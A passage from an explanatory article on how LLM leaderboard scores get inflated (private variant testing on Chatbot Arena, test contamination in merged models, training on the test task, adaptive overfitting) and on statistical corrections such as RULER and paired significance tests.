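To estimate what such testing gains, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants whose true ratings varied around 1,200 points. They generated votes, fitted ratings with the Bradley–Terry model and kept the highest. With 20 variants, the highest rating was about 50 points above what a single submission would get. A summary box in the revised paper still gives an older, larger figure of about 100 points from 10 variants.

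"The Leaderboard Illusion" also describes a test on the real site in March 2025. The researchers first submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal selection. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

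Each copy of the smaller model had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of 11. The difference between two such ratings has a standard error of about 15, so a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary luck. The 38-point gap between the larger models is 2.2 standard errors, which suggests but doesn't prove a real difference. The experiment therefore confirms that luck can move a model several places, but with only two copies it can't measure the average gain from choosing the better one.

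### Arena's reply, and what decides the dispute

Arena objected that the simulation in the paper's first version did not use Arena's rating method. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's team, Singh and colleagues had drawn numbers from a bell curve, so the result depended on the spread they chose. Arena ran its own simulation with the Bradley–Terry model and real data. It found "negligible differences" between the scores of 50 identical variants, and estimated that picking the best one added about 11 points after each had received 3,000 votes.

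The revised paper uses Bradley–Terry, so that objection no longer applies. Arena's other objection is still valid because the simulated variants differ in true rating, so the 50 points combine luck with the benefit of finding a better model. Arena considers finding the best model part of a benchmark's purpose.

How much of the gain is luck depends first on the number of votes per variant. For a model that wins about half of n votes, the standard error of the share of wins is 0.5/√n. Near an even match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by 0.144 percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives

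standard error of a rating ≈ 347/√n points

This agrees with Arena's published margins. For the leader in February 2026, with 6,583 votes, it gives a 95% margin of 8.4 points, and Arena printed 8. Multiplying the standard error by the expected largest of k errors gives the average inflation for identical variants:

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
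|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

This rough calculation gives 14 points, close to the 11 from Arena's more detailed simulation, so Arena's figure is plausible. An extra 11 points raises the chance of winning a vote from 50% to about 52%, which few users would notice. But only seven points separated first from second place on the text board in November 2026, so the same inflation can decide which model ranks first.

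The other deciding factor is how far the variants truly differ. An average gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their observed ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and luck would account for (6.3/27)², or about 5%, of the gain, which is roughly 3 points. With 1,000 votes each, luck would account for about 8 points. The rest of the gain would come from choosing a variant that voters prefer.

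Arena is right that luck alone produces much less than 50 points, and Singh and colleagues are right that private testing gives an advantage. Their second simulation, with two model families, showed that a developer who submits many variants can overtake one whose models are better on average but who submits only one. No public data show how far Meta's 27 variants differed or how many votes each received, so outsiders can't work out how much of Llama 4's gain was luck and how much was real. Even a real gain on Arena is a gain in votes, which a developer can achieve with a more pleasing style.

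In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) criticised Arena's first public response for leaving out the issue of picking the best of many hidden scores. Willison asked for a footnote to each top entry listing the number of variants tested and all their scores. This would be the most useful single reform for readers, since it would show how many candidates there were and roughly how much their scores varied.

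### Fresh votes and public copies

New votes after release reduce the inflation. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that it would disappear if Arena rated the released model on new votes alone. If Arena pools old and new votes, the remaining inflation is proportional to the share of old votes. With 2,000 votes from private testing, half the inflation remains after 2,000 new votes and a tenth after 18,000.

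Fresh votes don't help against another tactic, releasing several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Each copy collects its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky rating. This would be pointless on a fixed test, because identical models give nearly identical answers to the same items. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer gains from adding a copy of any model with a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or about 53%.

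They also ran simulations, using Arena's ratings of 1 January 2026 as the true ratings. One extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were larger on boards with fewer votes per pair of models, such as the coding board, and among models with similar ratings.

The remedy proposed by Hays and colleagues requires each developer to rank its own models. Arena would then lower the rating of any model that scored above one its developer had ranked higher. A developer that submits two identical copies has to name the better one before seeing the votes, so the extra copy brings almost no benefit. The method works less well if developers don't know which of their models is best, or misreport it. The researchers therefore suggest a version that ignores the developer's order once the votes clearly separate two models.

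### The Llama 4 version that Meta tested

The problem with Llama 4 went beyond the number of variants. When Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena score of 1,417. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version" with different weights from the model people could download. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first took the two for the same model.

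Arena said in the statement Willison reproduced that it was also adding the released version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place when Arena adjusted for style features such as length and formatting. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

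No correction for the winner's curse can help when the score describes a different model from the one released. A reader should check that the name and version on the leaderboard match the released weights before estimating any inflation.

### Arena's current rules

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish. It must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it retests the model. Arena now accepts only "first-party foundation models", a restriction that was not in the 30 April 2026 version of the policy. This appears to exclude most hobbyist fine-tunes and merges.

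Arena still lets developers test several variants privately and mentions no limit except its system's capacity. Developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant at any time. If a model is already public, the developer cannot stop Arena's testing once it starts, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every private result permanently and cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time, but the current policy includes neither rule.

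Arena marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes from before the model's release, and removes the mark after "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that any model with more than ten variants in parallel testing would be labeled provisional until it received 2,000 fresh votes. The current rules give no number and leave open whether the private votes stay in the rating.

### When the number stays unknown

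A rough count is often good enough, because inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. At 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 identical variants is inflated by only about 4 points more than the best of 10, and it matters much more to know whether there was one candidate or ten.

For a fixed test, a reader can get a minimum number of candidates by counting the related rows in the public data, excluding duplicates. Arena's rows can't be used this way, but a technical report may include the number of final versions the developer compared, and reports of code-named models can provide a minimum. If the developer discloses nothing, the reader can calculate the inflation for 10 and for 50 variants and check whether the lead exceeds it in both cases.

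## Checking whether an entry was tuned to the test

Readers who know how many candidates a developer chose an entry from can estimate how much luck raised its score. Tuning to the test is a separate problem, because it can raise the score of even a developer's only submission, often by more than luck would.

### Four routes to a higher score

A score can rise without the wider ability behind it in four ways.

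| Route | What happens | Where the advantage shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | The training data contain test items or close copies, and the model recalls the answers | On reworded items, or on new items of the same kind |
| Training on the test task | The developer trains for the test's format or subject, without its items | In another format, or once every model has had the same training |
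| Repeated feedback | The developer tries many settings and keeps those that raise the score | On new items, and on other tests of the same skill |
| Inheritance | A merge takes over weights from a parent that gained by another route | Wherever the parent's advantage shrinks |

In a discussion on the Open LLM Leaderboard, *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)*, Hugging Face's staff said that contamination included fine-tuning on a test set or on a rewording of it, such as "Is the answer three" for "Is the answer 3". If unrelated training data raised the scores, they called it transfer learning and had no objection.

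Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom search it for test items. Some detectors instead look for traces of memorised items in a model's output, but comparing scores works better. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, found that none of the detectors tested reliably separated contaminated mathematics items from clean ones.

### Comparing a test with a fresh version

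Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, defined contamination by its effect. In their definition, a model is contaminated if it does much better on a test than its results on a similar reference test would predict. This covers leaked items, but also settings chosen by repeated feedback. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference version of the test: paraphrases of its items, new items of the same kind, or a different test of the same skill.
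2. Run about 20 models from well-known developers on both versions. Sort the scores on each version and pair them by rank, best with best and so on down. A smooth curve through these pairs converts a score on the reference version into an expected score on the original, which corrects for any difference in difficulty.
3. Run the suspect model on both versions, and subtract its expected score on the original from its actual score.
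4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and items, to see whether chance could explain the difference.

In the worked example, a model scores 60% on the reference version, and the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72%, so the estimated effect is 35 points.

A drop in score means different things depending on the reference version. A model that fails on paraphrases has memorised the wording, which Dekoninck and colleagues consider the worst kind of contamination. A model that handles paraphrases but fails on new items has learned the test's particular problems. A drop that appears only on a different test is the mildest kind, and it can have innocent causes.

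To check the method, the researchers deliberately contaminated 61 models with half of each test and used the other half to measure the true effect. ConStat detected 98% of the models when it used new items as the reference. Paraphrases were less reliable. One version of Llama 2, fine-tuned on reworded GSM8K problems, had a true contamination effect of about 50 points. ConStat estimated the effect at 56 points using new items but −7 points using paraphrases, so the paraphrase comparison would have missed the contamination.

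Other work gives reason to distrust rewording. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried 20 ways of rewriting test items on ten models and five tests. None resisted contamination significantly better than the unchanged items on all five tests. New items take more work to write but make a stronger check. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, and found signs of overfitting in several model families, including Phi and Mistral.

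### The top three 7B models of May 2024

Dekoninck and colleagues applied ConStat to the three highest-ranked models with about 7 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard on 4 May 2024: Mistroll-7b-v2.2, Experiment26-7b and multi_verse_model. Compared with their results on different tests of the same skills, all three scored too high, by about 12 to 13 points on HellaSwag, 22 on ARC and 30 on GSM8K. Their GSM8K scores were about 7 points too high when compared with their results on new problems in the same style.

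The 7-point effect is the better evidence, although it is the smallest. GSM8K was compared with MathQA, which in this set-up required a one-token answer and so left no room for written reasoning. Microsoft's Phi-2 showed a 39-point effect on the same comparison, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format caused it.

Two details weaken the case against these particular developers. The three models' GSM8K scores lie within 0.2 points of each other, so the models are probably closely related and their results amount to little more than one result. Mistral 7B, a common base for merges at the time, also scored about 8 points higher on GSM8K than on new problems, and models built from it may have inherited the whole effect.

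yam-peleg, who made Experiment26, also had doubts, and in *Temporary removal of models for investigation* asked Hugging Face to suspend the scores of a whole series of models until someone had ruled out contamination and overfitting. The staff agreed and asked for links to the submission files, then closed the request for inactivity when none came. A later commenter asked whether the models were safe to use, since other people had already built merges and fine-tunes on them, but no one in the thread answered.

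### Garrulus and its descendants

The clearest case of inheritance began as an experiment in early 2024, when the developer UDKai published Garrulus, a 7B model "intentionally contaminated" with a slightly modified version of WinoGrande, the pronoun test on version 1 of the leaderboard. UDKai trained Garrulus on this data for two passes and also released Turdus, made from the same parent with a single pass. The parent's scores come from mlabonne's *NeuralMarcoro14-7B* and from the comparison UDKai published with Turdus.

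| Test | Parent | Turdus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 81.2 | 86.7 | +5.4 |
| ARC | 71.4 | 73.4 | +2.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.6 | 67.1 | +1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 87.6 | 88.6 | +1.0 |
| MMLU | 64.8 | 64.5 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K | 70.7 | 67.7 | −3.0 |
| Average of six | 73.6 | 74.7 | +1.1 |

WinoGrande alone accounts for 0.9 of the 1.1 points gained. The other five tests rose by 0.2 points on average, which is too little to distinguish from chance, though UDKai argued that this rise was worth considering before anyone flagged the model.

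Other developers then used both models in merges. *NexoNimbus-7B* combined Garrulus with DareVox-7B. It scored 84.8 on WinoGrande, still 3.6 points above Garrulus's parent, and its description page listed it as the fifth-best 7B model on the leaderboard. Another developer used NexoNimbus in a further merge. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed these and several other descendants, and reported that every 7B model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Hugging Face flagged the models on the list.

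In a discussion opened by CultriX, a commenter suspected contamination in NexoNimbus without using a family tree, because its WinoGrande score looked "insane". Any reader can make this check by looking for one test score that is out of line with the others. It works best when contamination is strong and confined to one test, and each further merge with clean models is likely to make the outlier less visible.

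Garrulus's parent, *NeuralMarcoro14-7B*, was under suspicion as well. It had been the top 7B model on 8 January 2024, and mlabonne had trained it from an earlier merge. In rishiraj's discussion *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a commenter traced that merge back to Marcoroni-7B-v3, which many users suspected of contamination. Nobody in the discussion proved the contamination, and Marcoroni disappeared from Hugging Face before the staff had flagged it. If the suspicion was right, the comparison in the table starts from a score that was already too high.

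mlabonne was embarrassed to have spread such models, wanted all of them flagged and had begun building new merges from cleaner parents. fblgit objected that flagging the top 50 would hide real progress, because a few leaked mathematics problems could not explain higher scores on ARC. Both can be right, since a model can improve and also have an inflated score.

Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. The discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* reports that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA. One participant traced the second dataset through four models: LeoScorpius trained on it, trinity-v1 included LeoScorpius, go-bruins-v2.1.1 built on trinity-v1, and GreenNodeLM-v3olet included go-bruins. Hugging Face ran a detection tool and concluded that the reported models were contaminated. TruthfulQA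 was the leaderboard's closest thing to a test of honesty, so this leak affects alignment claims more directly than a leak of a mathematics test would.

Tracing can also clear a model. The same participant had accused SOLAR-10.7B, then withdrew the accusation because the model's developers had used a cleaned version of the dataset. But tracing depends on what developers disclose, and Hugging Face's staff knew of no good way to make submitters declare their training data or parent models.

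### Training on the test task

Searching for leaked test items won't detect every kind of tuning. A developer who knows that a test uses multiple-choice questions can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but shows that it can determine which model looks better.

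They ran 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates the two effects:

score = guessing level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + error

C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and fitted the equation again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

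| Lead at equal computing power | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal task training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with task training over older models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same, after further equal training | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The last two rows show a check in which the researchers gave task training to only some of the older models. Those models gained a lead about as large as the newer models had, and it disappeared when the researchers gave all the models more of the same training.

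A second experiment makes leaked items an unlikely explanation. In the standard version of ARC and HellaSwag, the model never sees the options side by side, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. Memorising leaked items should have helped the newer models in both formats.

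After equal training, models trained with more computing power still scored higher, and the relationship became tighter, so the remedy didn't simply make all models look alike here. However, it measures how good a model can become after preparation, which is different from how well it performs as downloaded. A user who runs a downloaded fine-tune unchanged benefits from whatever task training it already has.

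Equal training also requires suitable data. When Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on a thousand examples from each of four datasets, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. ("Alignment" in their title means fitting a model to a task, not making it honest or harmless.) The model first practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then attempts each test question 32 times without seeing the correct answer, and attempts that match its own majority answer earn a reward.

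In previously published results, fine-tuned versions of the 7B model Qwen2.5-Math led their base model by 27 points on average, but the gap nearly vanished after the procedure. On another mathematics test, a fine-tune of Llama 3.2 led its base by 50.0% to 0.6% before the procedure and by 46.3% to 40.5% after it. Some models kept their advantage, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers. The procedure also raised the rank correlation between two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91, where 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order.

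To test whether practising on the test questions is a new form of contamination, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of a test and found almost the same scores on the other half. The method doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where agreement between attempts is a poor sign of correctness. Running it on GSM8K took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning. This is practical for a leaderboard operator, though hardly for a casual reader.

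When a claim about alignment rests on a fine-tuned model beating its own base model, much of the lead can come from familiarity with the kind of question, which the base model would gain with little training.

### Evidence that the order survives

Contamination matters less for a ranking if it raises all scores by similar amounts. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used data from ConStat to test whether contamination changes rankings. They ranked 47 public models on 3,691 items from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU, then on paraphrases of the same items. The rank correlation between the two was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

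The rankings agreed even though the method could detect contamination. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, one fell 17 places on the paraphrases and another fell 10, while a model trained only on GSM8K's legitimate practice set rose two. In simulations that contaminated half the models on half the items, the advantage from contamination had to reach about 16 points before the rank correlation fell below 0.97. For 95% of the real combinations of model and test, the estimated advantage was at most 3.5 points. Only three of 188 combinations looked contaminated on both paraphrases and new items, and all three involved large models from the Qwen1.5 and Yi families.

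This is strong evidence that leaked items did not seriously distort the ranking of well-known developers' models in 2024. Mathis likewise concluded that contamination could bring modest gains in mathematics but was unlikely to be the main reason for recent progress there.

The result is weaker than you might expect from the title. The method detects only differences between models, so it can't show that contamination raised every model's score. Small differences are equally consistent with very little memorisation. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that paraphrases also miss some contamination. A model contaminated with reworded GSM8K items rose three places instead of falling. The overall correlation with newly generated items was still 0.972, but on HellaSwag it was 0.86. Xiao and Cheng attribute the lower overall figure to noise from using different items, but Dekoninck and colleagues had found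 that several models, including Llama 3 70B and Yi-34B, scored 3 to 7 points too high on HellaSwag relative to new items.

The 47 models also differ widely in ability, from small early models to some with over 100 billion parameters. Contamination that adds five points to a model's score can reverse a half-point gap, but not a 20-point one. A shift of three places barely changes the correlation, even though it can move a model into or out of first place. The comparison also can't detect training on the test task, because a model that is good at multiple choice stays good at it when the questions are reworded.

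### Learning from the board's feedback

A developer can also overfit without training on any test item, by submitting a model and using its score to decide what to try next. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can do far more damage than picking the best of several finished models, because each new attempt builds on information from earlier scores.

Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no items with secret answers. Someone submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. Each scores about 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The submitter reverses every sheet that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote on each item. Every sheet now agrees with the secret answers slightly more often than not, by about 0.40/√n on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With k sheets and n items, where k is much smaller than n, the expected score is approximately

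1/2 + √(k/n)/π

That comes to 64%, although the submitter knows nothing and would get 50% on new items. Keeping only the best of the 100 sheets would give about 56%.

Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a defence in *The Ladder*. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a 2-point step and a best score of 80%, the leaderboard shows 80% for a submission that scores 81.2%, and 82% for one that scores 82.6%. The displayed score can rise at most 50 times, however many submissions arrive, so submitters learn too little to reconstruct the answers.

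Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score stays, up to a constant factor, below

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n items. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so thousands of attempts add little. But the guarantee needs a large test. For 1,000 submissions the expression is about 0.03 with a million items and 0.30 with 500, and an error limit of 30 points is useless on a leaderboard.

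In practice, contestants seem to overfit much less than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Contestants there see a public ranking throughout the contest, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final result. The researchers compared the public rankings with the final results and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

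### From Kaggle to boards full of merges

The Kaggle result doesn't apply directly to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lacked most of the conditions that protected Kaggle. Kaggle hid the answers and limited how often contestants could submit. The leaderboard's test items were public, so developers could test models on their own machines, which the Ladder would not have prevented. Kaggle's contestants also had a reason to avoid overfitting because they knew that unseen data would decide the winner, but the leaderboard had no such final round.

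Merging added a further risk because developers combined other people's highest-scoring models and kept the merges that scored best, so selection continued across the whole community. This resembles the majority vote over selected answer sheets, but merged models give much more similar answers than random sheets do, which limits the gain.

ConStat's three leading models show how hard the effect is to measure. Dekoninck and colleagues suspected that developers had chosen merge settings by test score. In the earlier example, the hobbyist's ten rounds of selection added 3.6 standard errors of luck, which is about 4 points on GSM8K's 1,319 problems if the hobbyist selected on that test alone. The three models scored about 7 points too high, with a lower confidence limit of about 3. Repeated selection could therefore explain all of the excess or only part of it, and leaked test problems would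 produce the same drop on new problems.

The evidence justifies more suspicion of a high-ranking merge than of a well-known developer's own model. For the developer's model, leaked test items probably shift the rank by a few places at most, and training on the test task is the larger concern. A merge's score is persuasive only if the merge does equally well on items written after its release, or if every model in its ancestry is documented and uncontaminated.

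## Correcting a top score and testing a lead on public data

Some leaderboards publish which items each model got right as well as its score. A reader can use these item-level results to estimate the winner's curse without guessing how many rivals are close competitors or how strongly their errors are correlated. The reader can also test whether the leader is really ahead. Neither calculation detects contamination or other tuning to the test, so a suspicious entry should pass the earlier checks first.

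### Correcting the top score with RULER

Xu and colleagues call their procedure the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER. It starts from a table with one row per item and one column per model, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. It uses the bootstrap, a standard technique that simulates a new test by drawing items at random from the existing one.

1. Draw m of the N items at random, returning each item before the next draw. RULER sets m to N^0.9, rounded down, which gives 268 for a 500-item test. Each draw takes the item's whole row, so models that tend to fail the same items still do.
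2. Score all the models on this resample and rank them again.
3. Take the resample's winner and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because errors are larger on a smaller test.
6. Subtract the result from the top score on the leaderboard.

correction = √(m/N) × average of (resample winner's score on the resample − its score on the full test)

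Suppose the winner of one resample scores 80.6% on that resample and 78.8% on the full test, an excess of 1.8 pp. If the excess averages 1.5 pp over all the resamples, the correction is 0.73 × 1.5 = 1.1 pp. The excess measures the winner's luck because the full-test scores stand in for the true scores.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Each correction applies to a rank rather than a particular model, because it measures the average luck of whichever model holds that rank.

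### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails when models are tied

An ordinary bootstrap draws as many items as the test has (m = N). When the leading models are equally good, this underestimates how much the top score is inflated. One of them leads on the real test by chance, and the bootstrap treats that lead as a real difference. That model then comes first in too many resamples, so the bootstrap attributes too little of its score to luck. A longer test doesn't help, because the chance lead and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

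Drawing fewer items makes the resamples noisier but doesn't change the gap that luck created between the tied models, so they look nearly tied again. Multiplying the measured inflation by √(m/N) then scales it to the full test.

For two tied models, the formula for a two-model contest given earlier shows the size of the effect. Replace the true gap g with the lucky gap, adjust the noise for a resample of m items, and average over all the gaps that luck could produce. The result is

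share of the inflation recovered = 1/√(1 + m/N)

An ordinary bootstrap recovers 71% of the inflation. Drawing RULER's 268 items out of 500 recovers 81%, and drawing 41 would recover 96%. In the earlier example of two models half a point apart, Xu and colleagues' corrections removed 82% of the inflation with 268 items and 96% with 41.

Very small resamples subtract too much because they blur real differences. In the example with true scores of 50% and 60%, there was almost no inflation to remove, but RULER still subtracted 0.18 pp with 268 items and 0.82 pp with 41. No resample size m suits every leaderboard. The researchers chose theirs before looking at the results, and on every benchmark it gave the smallest correction of the six they tried, so their estimates of inflation are cautious.

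### What the audit of 14 benchmarks found

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. Each leaderboard entry is a model combined with agent software. On 27 February 2026 the leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. RULER's correction was 1.12 percentage points for first place and smaller for second. Xu and colleagues subtracted the average of the two corrections, 0.90 points, from both leaders' scores, which lowered them to 78.3%.

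The table shows this result beside seven others from the audit. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service, LiveBench covers several skills, and AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use a language model as judge. The data date from August 2024 to April 2026, so they show how large the corrections can be, but not which models lead now.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
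|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
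| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |

Half of the 14 corrections exceeded 1 percentage point (pp). The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07 pp, came from tests with 50 items, and the smallest, 0.09 pp, came from WildBench, which has 988 items. AlpacaEval 2 had the most models but a correction of only about half a point, so having many models does not by itself mean a large inflation. In 12 benchmarks, several models shared the leading tier.

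The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 percentage points. The researchers advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the estimated inflation. This is a sensible rule of thumb but not a proper test, because the previous record was also a selected score and the errors in the two scores partly cancel.

### How RULER forms the leading tier

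RULER also records how often each model takes each rank in the resamples. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. RULER then drops the best 10% and worst 10% of each model's resampled ranks to get its rank interval, which ran from 1 to 6 for both leaders.

RULER builds the leading tier by starting with the top model and adding the next model down the leaderboard as long as all the intervals in the tier still share at least one rank. For the 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified, that rank was sixth. Being in the leading tier therefore doesn't mean that a model could plausibly be the best. The two entries tied for ninth place are in the tier, but their intervals run from rank 5 to rank 21.

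The size of the tier also depends on the settings. Keeping 95% of the resampled ranks instead of 80% enlarges it from 13 entries to 24. It shrinks to four when the resampling shifts all the problems from one repository together, as might happen if a model handles one codebase unusually well. Part of this drop probably comes from a difference in method, because the repository version uses the noise of the full test, while the standard version uses the larger noise of 268 items. The correction for first place changes less, from 1.12 pp in the standard version to 1.16 pp in the repository version.

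### How accurate the correction is

Xu and colleagues checked RULER on real data by randomly splitting each benchmark's items in half 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models on one half and rescored the winner on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points before correction and 0.73 after. Both figures come from half-length tests, where the inflation is about 1.4 times as large as on the full test.

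The correction was less reliable on individual short tests. On LiveBench's 50 instruction items, it left 3.2 of the 7.8 points of error uncorrected, and on Tau2-Bench's 50 airline items, it subtracted 1.6 points too much.

The researchers also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, which includes random error as well as bias.

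| Correction | Winner's remaining bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 pp | 1.97 pp |
| Shrinkage towards the other models | 1.10 pp | 1.75 pp |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 pp | 1.62 pp |
| RULER | 0.21 pp | 1.55 pp |
| Repeated splitting in half | 0.06 pp | 1.64 pp |

Shrinkage removed less than a quarter of the bias, probably because the leaderboard has a long tail of weak entries. RULER's corrected score had the smallest typical error, but that error, 1.55 percentage points, was still larger than the correction. The method removes the luck that winners have on average, but it can't measure how lucky this particular winner was.

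RULER also treats the published answers and grades as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from rerunning a model or a judge. It covers only the models in the table, so private variants must be accounted for separately.

### Testing a single lead

Two models on the same test answer the same items, so their lead depends only on the items where exactly one of them is right. If A alone is right on b items and B alone on c, A leads by (b − c)/n on a test of n items, and

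standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A lead of 2 pp on 500 items is a lead of ten items. If model A alone is right on 30 items and model B alone on 20, the standard error is 1.4 pp and the lead could easily be luck. If the counts are 15 and 5, the standard error is 0.9 pp and the lead is 2.2 standard errors. Closely related merges agree on most items, so a small lead between them can be better supported than the same lead between unrelated models.

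Turning the formula around gives the test length needed to detect a lead. If d is the share of items on which exactly one model is right, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level requires about

items needed = 7.8 × d / gap²

With d at 10%, a gap of 2 pp requires nearly 2,000 items.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to real leaderboards. It calls a pair of models unresolved if the test has too few items to reliably detect the gap between them, though the gap may still be real. On version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs were unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten were unresolved. Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut that takes the formula for separate samples and adjusts it for correlation. For close scores, the shortcut gives only half the number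 of items needed, and widely used software makes the same mistake.

If a leaderboard publishes only total scores, a reader can treat the errors as independent. The difference between the scores in the example then has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. This usually overstates the noise, so a lead that passes the test is safe, but many real leads will fail it.

### What counts as an independent item

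These formulas assume independent questions, but questions on one subject often favour the same model. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, grouping questions by subject raises the number of unresolved neighbours from four of nine to six of nine.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, showed how much the choice of what counts as one observation can matter. They used results from 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The test appeared to separate the models clearly when they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation. But when they treated each subject as one observation, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. Variation between subjects mattered more than variation between wordings.

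Intervals that treat every answer as independent support conclusions only about the questions on the test. A claim that a model is better in general also covers subjects the test left out, so it needs the wider intervals.

On a very large test, a lead can also be real but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a chosen margin, such as 2 percentage points, rather than zero. The reader should choose the margin before seeing the scores.

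### Confidence sets for ranks

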